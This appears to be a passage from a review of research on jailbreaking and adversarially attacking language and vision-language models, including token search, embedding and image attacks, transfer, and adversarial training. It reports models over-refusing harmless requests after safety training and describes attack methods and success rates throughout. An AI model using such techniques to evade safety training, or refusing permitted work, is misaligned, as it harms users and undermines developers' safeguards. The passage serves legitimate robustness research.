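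The largest Pythia model has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the ratio of input bits to output bits stays between 15 and 25. Fort also compared the attack on activations with one that replaces whole tokens. In Pythia 70M, controlling one output token required replacing about eight input tokens, whereas changing the activations of one token controlled 24 output tokens. The attack on activations was therefore about 200 times stronger per token. The two attacks were much closer per bit, and replacing tokens was more efficient, needing 8.3 input bits per output bit compared with 21.7 for changing activations. An attacker who can only type text is at a disadvantage largely because a token carries so few bits.

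Dimension doesn't explain everything, though. Pythia 1.4B, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same number of activations per token, but an attacker could control three times as many output tokens in Pythia 1.4B as in Phi-1. Training presumably matters too.

Part of the result also follows from counting. A model that always picks the most likely token gives one output for each input, so an attacker with $B$ bits of control can choose among at most $2^B$ outputs. The maximum length of text that an attacker can force on any model is therefore proportional to $B$. The more informative finding is that most of the models fell short of this maximum by a similar factor.

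Fort didn't limit the size of the alterations, so the experiment measured how much control an attacker can gain, rather than how small a change can cause an error. For small changes, adversarial training is good evidence that dimension isn't the only cause of vulnerability, because it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to more than 70% without changing the number of pixels or labels. A large input gives an attacker many possible changes to try, and training affects how many of them succeed.

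A jailbreak also differs from forcing a model to output an exact text, because many different forbidden answers would count as a success. The attacker only has to change whether the model refuses, which is closer to changing one of two labels. On this view, a chat model's refusals should be about as easy to overturn as an image classifier's labels, even though its answers are long. This is conjecture, because Fort used random tokens as targets and tested small models without safety training.

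### Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt point out in *Jailbroken* (2023) that a jailbreak gets a language model to do something it can already do, whereas an attack on an image classifier causes a mistake. They therefore looked at how developers train models to refuse, and proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work.

One is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that brings these aims into conflict. According to Wei and colleagues, the conflict is part of the training objective itself. They cite InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training GPT-4 built on. In simplified form, its objective was to maximise

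$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[\log\pi_\theta(z)] .$$

The term $r(x,y)$ scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their earlier values, and the last term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text $z$. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between these terms. Training therefore involves a trade-off between giving safe answers and staying close to what the model learned before, and making the model larger doesn't remove it.

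The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers far more languages, formats and codes than its safety training does, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety tests. They labelled the answers by hand. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none.

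To test for competing objectives, the researchers used two kinds of instruction that made a refusal an unlikely way to continue. They compared each with a version of similar form that left room for a refusal. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests with the first kind of instruction and 6% with its harmless counterpart. With the second kind, it answered 25%, and none with the counterpart. The content of the instructions evidently mattered, not just their unusual form. But the effect depended on the model. Claude answered none of the requests with the first kind and 16% with the second.

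To test mismatched generalisation, they wrote the requests in a common computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the requests and gave forbidden answers to only 3% of them, compared with 34% for the more capable GPT-4. Greater ability made the model more vulnerable, as the explanation predicts when safety training doesn't keep pace with ability.

Combinations of attacks were much stronger. The best combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude, and every request succeeded on each model with at least one method. Claude refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but this did not protect it from other attacks.

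This evidence is indirect because the researchers had no access to the models' training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for some failures as poorly understood.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that a model resists some attacks individually but not in combination, and presents this as further support for mismatched generalisation. We would expect this result if safety training covered only the individual attacks, but also if each attack made a refusal slightly less likely and the effects added up, so it doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

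### The first few tokens of an answer

Safety-trained models often refuse in stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave a Llama 2 chat model 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with one of two such phrases. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest much as it was.

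The researchers first tested whether a refusing phrase is enough by itself to prevent harmful answers. Without safety training, Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions. When the researchers started each answer with a refusing phrase and let the model continue, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. Even a model without safety training has learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfil it. Training could therefore make a model appear safe just by making the first few tokens of a refusal more likely.

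To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their original versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. If the two versions assign probabilities $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ to each possible next token $v$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} ,$$

which is zero if they agree completely. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Some of this drop might have occurred anyway, since any two models tend to agree more as a text becomes more predictable. But the safety-trained models also behaved as the explanation predicts. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than 50% as the beginning grew longer.

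Normal training has few chances to correct this. People who write example answers have little reason to write one that starts by complying and then refuses. When the model learns from scores on its own answers, nearly all its answers to harmful requests soon begin with a refusal, so training rarely penalises what the model would have written after a different opening.

The explanation also accounts for how easily further training can undo a refusal. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. The training changed the model's probabilities most for the first few tokens of an answer.

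*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites the 2024 paper for this, so it adds little evidence about newer models. Its training method teaches the model to assess a request before answering. The effect of training is then spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision whether to answer. Shallow safety training thus seems to result from common training methods rather than from an unavoidable property of language models.

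### A direction for refusal

The activations at one point in a model can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) finds a direction in this space by taking the difference between a model's average position for harmful instructions and its average for harmless ones.

The direction controlled refusal. Chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they complied far more often when the researchers removed the direction from their activations. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. Because the researchers both removed and added the direction, this is stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

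The finding resembles the linear explanation for images. If refusal depends on how far the activations extend in one direction, many small changes in that direction could add up to a large effect. But the researchers changed the activations directly, so the experiment doesn't show that jailbreaks written in ordinary text work by shifting activations in that direction.

Later studies suggest that a single direction is too simple an explanation of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including ones where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear, and found a different direction for each. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing what it should and refusing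 too much. The paper attributes this to a core of features that the different kinds share, and says the remaining features affect the style of the refusal. Refusal may therefore still depend on a fairly small part of what a model represents.

*Minionese* also describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Under some jailbreaks, a model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it. This fits competing objectives well, because something other than a failure to recognise harm must have prevented the refusal. It could also fit mismatched generalisation, if the model had learned to recognise many forms of harm but to refuse only some of them.

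### Which explanations carry over?

The explanations for jailbreaks describe different parts of the same process, so several can be true at once. A conflict between instructions and refusal could make the model less likely to begin with the usual opening of a refusal, and it would then continue much as it would have without safety training. Wei and colleagues found a hint of such a connection in the experiment with encoded requests. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 9% of requests when only the request was encoded, and to 34% when the answer was encoded too. They suggest that the part of the answer already written helps determine whether the model refuses.

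Competing objectives and shallow safety training are specific to safety-trained language models. An ordinary image classifier has only one objective, to give the right label, and because its answer is a single label, training can't shape the start of the answer and neglect the rest. Mismatched generalisation has a partial counterpart in image classifiers, which also fail on pictures unlike those in their training set. But a classifier that mislabels a car in fog can't recognise the car in those conditions, while a jailbroken model keeps its abilities and fails only to refuse.

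The explanations based on linearity and dimension are the most likely to apply to both kinds of model. Both process their input as long lists of numbers, and an attacker who can alter a language model's embeddings, or an image it accepts as input, can change those numbers directly, much as an attacker of an image classifier can. The explanations may also hold for text classifiers, which have few labels and often change their answer after one or two edits to the text.

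Non-robust features are a more speculative explanation for jailbreaks written in readable prose. Many of the attacks that Wei and colleagues studied use instructions that a person can understand, whereas a non-robust feature in an image is a pattern that people don't notice. If a readable instruction overturns a refusal by creating a conflict between two things the model has learned, the attack may work without a hidden pattern.

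Prompt injection doesn't fit any of these explanations well. The planted instruction may ask for something the developer permits, so the model has no harmful request to refuse. A form of mismatched generalisation might still be responsible if training included too few examples of instructions that the model should ignore because of their source. But the experiments on safety training and the refusal direction all used requests from a user, so they can't confirm this.

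## Why is the worst input harder to find in text than in an image?

Attackers of image classifiers and chat models both search for an input that maximises some quantity, such as the probability of a wrong label or a forbidden answer. For images, gradients make this search fast and reliable. Anyone with a language model's weights can also compute gradients, but gradients are much harder to use on text. A failed search for a jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed search for an adversarial image.

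### Steps that end between tokens

Pixel values are discrete too, because image files store them as whole numbers. An attacker who uses gradients to find a successful change must round it before saving the image. But rounding moves each value by at most 0.5, which is small compared with the usual limit of 8 on how far an attack may move it, so the attack usually still works.

Tokens are much further apart than pixel values. Pythia 1.4B, one of the models in Fort's experiment, represents each of its roughly 50,000 tokens as a list of 2,048 numbers, called an embedding. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about $10^{616}$ possible lists, and only about 50,000 of them would represent tokens. A gradient step away from one token's embedding almost always ends at a list that matches no token. The attacker can round it to the nearest token, but after a small step that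 is usually the original token, and after a large step the gradient no longer describes the loss accurately.

An image is easier to search than text, even though it has far more possible versions, because the gradient shows at every step how to improve all the pixels at once. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the number of possibilities for MiniGPT-4, an open model that reads images as well as text. An image takes up 32 token positions in this model and has about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible versions, while there are only $10^{128}$ possible sequences of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

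### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients without leaving the set of real texts. Suppose that a text has token $a$ at some position, and the attacker is considering token $b$ instead. Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be their embeddings, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the embedding at that position. Then

$$J(b)-J(a)\approx g\cdot(e_b-e_a).$$

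This first-order approximation assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate all the way from $e_a$ to $e_b$. (Ebrahimi and colleagues write it in an equivalent form, with each token as a list that has a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else.)

Estimating the effects of swaps from the gradient is faster than testing each swap. In a text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, an attacker can make about a million single swaps, and testing them all would take about a million runs of the model. One run and one gradient computation give $g$ at every position, and each estimate then takes only simple arithmetic.

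A toy classifier shows how the estimate works and how it can mislead. It rates the sentence "The acting was ___" using only the last word, and each word's embedding has two numbers. The first number is 1 if the word refers to a merit and −1 if it refers to a fault. The second is 1 if that merit or fault is present and −1 if it is absent. The score is the product of the two numbers, and a positive score means a positive review.

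The original word is "good", with the embedding $(1,1)$ and a score of 1. The correct label is positive, so let the loss be minus the score, $J=-e_1e_2$. Its gradient at "good" is $g=(-e_2,-e_1)=(-1,-1)$. For the swap to "flawed", which has the embedding $(-1,1)$, the estimate is

$$(-1)(-1-1)+(-1)(1-1)=2 .$$

| Replacement for "good" | Embedding | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
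| flawed | (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| charmless | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| flawless | (−1, −1) | 4 | 0 |

The estimate ranks "flawless" as the most damaging swap, although that swap doesn't change the score. The gradient measures the effect of changing each number while the other stays the same. Changing either number alone turns praise into criticism, and the estimate adds those two effects. But "flawless" changes both numbers, and the second change turns the criticism back into praise.

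The gradient is accurate for small changes. If the embedding could move from $(1,1)$ to $(0.9,0.9)$, the estimated rise in loss would be 0.2 and the actual rise 0.19. But no word has that embedding, and the nearest word is still "good". Following the gradient further leads toward $(0,0)$, which is equally far from all four words.

Attackers therefore use the estimate to choose which swaps to try. HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each swap and keeps working on several partly altered texts, in case the swap that looked best doesn't lead to a successful attack. Later methods also run the model on a shortlist of candidates and keep the one that works best.

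Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly tested HotFlip on a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. When the search could change up to a tenth of the characters, the classifier gave a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. The search succeeded less often when it swapped whole words under strict constraints on meaning and grammar. One or two swaps fooled a classifier of film reviews on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

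The researchers also trained the news classifier to resist attack. Training on HotFlip's edits lowered the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, while training on small changes to the embeddings lowered it only to 87.4%. The embedding changes were easier to compute, but they didn't correspond to any text the classifier would receive.

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues applied this kind of search to chat models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts the search at 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a string of only 20 tokens.

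### Text attacks that failed and image attacks that worked

Shortly before Zou's team published its method, Carlini and colleagues tested existing attacks on chat models in the 2023 study that defined failure by a model's output alone. They took harmless conversations from a public dataset and tried to make each model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens before or after the user's question. Chat software adds a marker after the user's message to open the model's turn, so the attacker never controlled the last tokens before the answer.

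The experiments used two attacks, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA swaps tokens much as HotFlip does, while GBDA uses gradients to adjust the probability of choosing each token. The three models were GPT-2, which is older and was not trained to chat; a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to be safe; and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that had also learned to avoid toxic answers.

| Model | ARCA, before question | ARCA, after question | GBDA, before question | GBDA, after question |
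|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna looks robust here, especially compared with LLaMA when ARCA's tokens came after the question. To find out whether the attacks were just too weak, Carlini and colleagues ran them on test cases they had already solved by brute force.

After the word "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but if the text begins "The first name [Barack", it will probably close the bracket. The researchers put up to a million beginnings in front of such a prompt, recorded the next token GPT-2 produced after each, and chose the rarest as the target. The attacks then had to find any beginning that produced that token. ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems when it could use as many tokens as the known solution, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many. GBDA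 solved 3.1% and 9.5% under the same limits.

The brute-force search required too much compute to repeat on the larger models, and the target tokens weren't toxic. The test therefore proves that the attacks often miss solutions on GPT-2, an easier model to attack, but not that solutions existed on Vicuna.

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that read pictures as well as text. In these models, an encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a connector turns those into embeddings, which the language model processes along with the embeddings of the user's words. An attacker can compute gradients through the whole system, from the probability of a toxic answer back to the pixels. They started from random images and ran projected gradient descent for up to 500 steps. They used the same toxic phrases as targets and took conversations from the same source as before.

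The attack succeeded every time on all four models (LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4). Small changes to the image were enough, although the researchers set no real limit on their size. LLaVA needed the smallest changes, with an average $\ell_2$ norm of 0.86, compared with 2.51 to 3.91 for the others. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, but these averages differ only by a factor of about three to five.

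The crude test for toxicity checked only for the target word, so some of the successes are doubtful. In one case, Vicuna swore at the user, then wrote that it was joking and was programmed to be polite. The researchers noticed fewer than ten such cases, and counting them as successes could only overstate how well the text attacks worked. For the image attacks, they also gave examples in which the models produced more than a single toxic word. One model wrote a polite letter when asked for a vile one, but wrote an abusive letter when it also received an altered image. These examples don't show how often the attack has this effect.

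The comparison between text and images isn't controlled, because the attacker could change every pixel in a picture but only 30 tokens of text, and the tests used different models. The images prove that some embeddings make a language model produce toxic text, but there may be no sequence of real tokens that has a similar effect.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would succeed anyway, and Zou's team soon developed one. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports that it succeeded on 99.0% of harmful requests with Vicuna and 56.0% with Llama 2. The two studies measured success differently, so the 99% and 8% figures aren't directly comparable, but Vicuna's apparent robustness had evidently depended on the attacks being weak.

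### A more closely matched comparison

Qi and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4 with both images and text. In each case, they searched for an input that would make the same 66 hateful sentences more probable, using 5,000 steps and controlling 32 token positions. The text search required about 12 times as much computation as the image search. They then combined the resulting image or text with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each, and judged the answers by hand. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

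| Attack | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Image, changes up to 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Text, no limit | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The unlimited image worked best in every category. The text worked better than the slightly altered image on disinformation, but it made the model less likely to help with violence and crime than with no attack. With only 40 instructions in four categories, some of these differences may be due to chance.

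A larger test used 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic answers. MiniGPT-4 gave a toxic answer 34.8% of the time without an attack, 54.8% with the attack text, 53.6% with the slightly altered image and 66.0% with the image that could be altered without limit. The text search did about as well as an image search with a fairly tight limit, but it took much more computation. Qi and colleagues warn that better text search could narrow the gap, which is sensible because their search method was older than Zou's.

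Some models are harder to attack through images than others, at least when the changes have to be small. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tests attacks that alter an image to make small open models produce a particular wrong result. With the larger changes, the attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, but they succeeded only around 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision however much change the researchers allowed.

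### Changing the embeddings directly

If text attacks are difficult because the search has to end on real tokens, they should become easy when the attacker doesn't have to use tokens. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can do this by replacing a token's embedding with numbers of their choice. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues described such attacks as considerably more powerful than attacks on tokens, at least for the time being.

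Their 2024 study measured how much more powerful. The attacker adds one or more embeddings $e$ after a harmful request $r$ and repeatedly adjusts them by

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_e L(r,e_t,y)\big),$$

where $L$ is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with a compliant sentence $y$. This is the same kind of step that attackers use on images, except that the minus sign lowers the loss of an answer the attacker wants instead of raising the loss of the correct label. The attacker doesn't have to keep the embeddings within any limit or round them to tokens.

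Adding a single embedding made open models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, comply with every harmful request at some point during the search. The exception was Vicuna 7B, which complied with 99.4%. Schwinn and colleagues report that the search was orders of magnitude faster than earlier attacks. When they optimised embeddings on half of the requests and tested them on the other half, the models also complied with almost all of the test requests at some point.

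The way these figures were measured favors the attacker. A request counted as successful if any of many attempts during the search worked, and the program that checked the answers mainly looked for the absence of refusal phrases. In one setting, the success rate was 100% over all the attempts, but 68.5% when the researchers counted only the first time the model began with the target sentence. The higher figure is still relevant to someone who runs the model privately, because they can make as many attempts as they like.

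The same attack recovered information that developers had tried to remove from models. One of these models was a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It gave more correct answers with the altered embeddings than it did to direct questions, so the training had hidden some of the information without removing it.

An attacker can't type an embedding into a chat window, so these results apply directly only to attackers who have the model's weights. These attackers could also remove the safety training by training the model further, though Schwinn and colleagues found that changing the embeddings took less computation. Some researchers try to turn the embeddings back into text. For example, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) adds a penalty during the search so that the search ends with usable tokens.

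### Do attacks transfer to other models?

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can't compute its gradients, but can run the search on a model whose weights they have and try the result on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, and Zou's team reported that their text strings transferred from open models to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. One might expect image jailbreaks to transfer at least as well, since images give attackers so much control over models that read them.

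*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether images optimised to jailbreak some models would also work on others, using more than 40 open models. Every image worked on the model it was optimised for. An image optimised for eight models at once worked on all eight, and took about as many steps to find as an image for one. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

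Jailbreak images transferred only between very similar models, and often only partly. When models had started from identical weights and some had received extra training data, an image made for one raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. The effect weakened as a model received more training. An image made to attack eight close relatives of a model together worked almost perfectly on the model itself, unless its training had followed a different sequence of stages. Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find broadly transferable image jailbreaks despite serious effort, but they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

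*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why an attack on a model's input can transfer to another model, while an attack on its internal numbers usually can't. Models trained on similar data learn to respond to the same inputs in similar ways, but they may represent those inputs internally with quite different numbers.

Suppose a second classifier uses the same two numbers for every word as the toy classifier, but with opposite signs. A word's score is the product of its two numbers, so each word has the same score in both classifiers. Replacing "good" with "flawed" lowers the score from 1 to −1 in both. In the first classifier, an attacker who can alter embeddings gets the same effect by adding $(-2,0)$ to the embedding of "good". In the second, "good" is $(-1,-1)$, so adding $(-2,0)$ gives $(-3,-1)$ and raises the score from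 1 to 3.

Gupta and colleagues prove a more general version for two networks that compute the same function but whose internal representations differ by a random rotation in $H$ dimensions. They assume that the output is a weighted sum of the internal numbers. An attack on the first network's representation is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way, and the average size of its effect, relative to its effect on the first, is about

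$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}} .$$

With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%.

Their experiments with language models agree with this. They optimised 80 embeddings to jailbreak one model and put them into others of the same width, where the embeddings mostly had no effect. The embeddings did transfer among 13 versions of a small Llama 3 model, whose internal representations had stayed very similar through further training. They also optimised text strings on two models that can read pictures as well as text, and these strings transferred to other models, though with success rates from 0 to 100%.

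Image jailbreaks behave like attacks on internal numbers, even though every model receives the same pixels. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the connector, which each model learns separately, so the same picture becomes different embeddings in different models. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised a picture's embeddings directly against the language model, the attack did transfer. This would also explain why sharing an image encoder wasn't enough for attacks to transfer in the earlier study.

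The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Real models differ by more than a rotation, and the results of the attacks with 80 embeddings varied widely between runs. Gupta and colleagues also tested only models with a separate connector, but some models process images and text together from the start.

Other studies have found some transfer. Images that Qi and colleagues made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic answers from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, and from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA, which in their test used a different one. For each pair of models, they reported the result for the most successful of several images. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a rise in toxicity falls short of a full jailbreak, in which the model gives useful answers to harmful requests.

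Attacks seem to transfer between models more easily when the attacker only wants a model to misdescribe a picture. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% for this goal on closed models, including GPT-4.5. This goal is closer to fooling an image classifier, where researchers already knew that attacks transfer. Access to the model still makes a large difference in *Answer It or Not?* (2026), where image attacks succeed more than 92% of the time on average when the attacker has the model, and much less often when the attacker has to transfer them.

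### Has automated text search caught up with people?

Nobody looks for adversarial images by hand, because no person could work out whether to raise or lower each of 150,528 pixel values. With text, people have an advantage over a program that swaps tokens because they understand what they write. They can invent a pretext, notice why the model refused and try a different argument.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that human experts still routinely did better than automated attacks on language models, including in tests of defences. They called gradient-based text attacks "still unreliable", because small changes in wording can have large, hard-to-predict effects on a model's behaviour. They generally recommended methods that work on the text itself, such as having another language model propose and revise whole prompts. That model can make the kinds of changes a person would make,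 without needing gradients.

Gradient search has improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with access to a model's weights wrote search algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones when given the same amount of compute. This doesn't show that the new algorithms would also beat skilled people.

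## Can a language model be trained or proved to be robust?

The two main ways to make image classifiers robust are adversarial training and certified robustness, which is a mathematical proof that no input in a stated set makes the model fail. Both depend on the perturbation set, which is the set of changes to the input that are allowed. For images, these changes are small, and an attack can search them quickly and a proof can cover them all. Researchers have had to adapt both methods for language models because someone could type far too many different texts for an attack to search quickly or a proof to cover.

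### The cost of searching during training

Adversarial training generates new attacks throughout training. Ten gradient steps are usually enough to find an attack on an image. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the text search that Zou's team developed, takes about 256,000 runs of the model to find one adversarial string of 20 tokens. Training for 2,000 steps with 32 harmful requests per step would need 64,000 such strings, or about 16 billion runs of the model.

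In 2024 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training with R2D2, which keeps a pool of attack strings and improves them gradually instead of starting each search from scratch. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) calculates that R2D2 still needs 2,570 passes through the model per attack, and about 166 million for the whole training run.

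Their own method attacks the embeddings of a request instead of its tokens. Ten gradient steps take 20 passes, and a full training run takes 234,000 passes in one version of the method and about 553,000 in another. One weight update took 3.2 seconds on a single processor, compared with 26 minutes for R2D2, although R2D2 processed four times as many examples per update.

### The changed objective

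Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ and a safe answer $y$, which was always the same short refusal. The attack adds a change $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token $i$ in the request, and looks for the changes that make the harmful answer most probable:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \log p_\theta\big(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta\big).$$

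$E(x)$ stands for the embeddings of the request. The limit $\varepsilon$ was usually 5% to 10% of the average size of a token's embedding. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat{y})}\Big[-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)+\log p_\theta\big(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big].$$

The first term makes the refusal more probable under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less probable. The last term trains the model on ordinary requests $u$ with good answers $v$. Without it, the model could minimise the other terms by refusing everything.

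In Madry and colleagues' adversarial training for images, the attacker raises the same loss that the trainer lowers. In the language-model version, the attacker pursues one particular harmful answer, while the trainer also has to keep the model useful. CAPO, the variant that takes 553,000 passes, uses no ordinary conversations and instead penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities.

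### Robustness and needless refusals

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the method on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives results for Zephyr 7B on 40 harmful requests for each attack and 40 harmless ones. Unlike GCG, PAIR produces readable prompts.

| Training | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
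| R2D2, trained on attack strings | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Trained on embedding attacks | 99% | 5% | 10% |

R2D2 stopped the kind of attack it had trained on but was much less effective against readable prompts. (Xhonneux and colleagues give its PAIR figure as 60% in their table but 40% in their text. Either is far above 10%.)

R2D2 also made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests. These were phrased as commands, like the harmful requests in the training data, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. It wouldn't respond to "Tell me a story", but would tell one if the user asked politely. It also complied with some harmful requests when they were phrased politely.

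Training on embeddings also makes models refuse more harmless questions, although the effect on Zephyr was barely visible in the test of 40 harmless requests. When the researchers put 5,700 exam questions to the models in chat form, the original Zephyr refused none, the version trained on embeddings refused 217, and R2D2 refused 308. The effect on the harmless requests was larger for Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which answered 97.5% of them before the same training and 65% after. With CAPO it answered 90% and resisted GCG and PAIR every time, but an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance still succeeded on 17.5% of requests.

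The attacks during training seem to provide the protection. CAPO lowered GCG's success rate on Google's Gemma 2B by 52.5 percentage points, while the same training without attacks lowered it by 2.5. A version of CAPO with a single attack step lowered it by 62.5 points, with no sign of the collapse that one-step training can cause in image classifiers. But this was a preliminary test with one attack, and the collapse in image classifiers only shows up under stronger attacks.

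### Training on inputs that nobody can type

The drawback of embedding attacks is that the altered embeddings match no real text. Token embeddings are so far apart that the perturbation set almost certainly contains only one text a user could type, the original request. Any protection that training on these attacks gives against real jailbreaks is therefore a side effect. A low training loss is evidence about inputs that no user can send, whereas for images it is direct evidence about the inputs an attacker may use.

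The side effect can be large, as it was for Zephyr, but it isn't reliable. After the same kind of training, GCG's success rate on Mistral 7B fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%. A small change to each embedding leaves the request with the same number of tokens in the same order, whereas PAIR can replace the whole prompt.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which take less compute, can substitute for GCG. But the p-value they report implies that they compared only four models, all versions of Gemma, and the comparison doesn't include readable jailbreaks.

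Some theory helps explain why the protection carries over. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses training on embedding attacks in a very simplified, linear version of a language model, and measures robustness against attacks that add a suffix. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result, that training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes whose length grows with the square of that length. Doubling the training length would then roughly quadruple the length a model can withstand. Both results are about added strings, so they don't cover an attacker who rewrites the request.

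The alternative is to train on real text, and the method that takes the least computation is to collect attacks once and reuse them. *SecPO* (2026) compares the two approaches for prompt injection on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on a fixed set of written injections, 1.8% of attacks succeeded on one test. After six versions of embedding training, 2.2% to 7.0% succeeded, so the extra computation brought no benefit. Ebrahimi and colleagues similarly found in 2017 that training news classifiers on real character edits protected them better than training on small changes to embeddings.

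An attacker can look for something outside a fixed collection, so *SecPO* also trains against injections that a search optimises for the current model. After about 30 training steps, the search rarely found an injection that worked.

### Perturbing the model's activations

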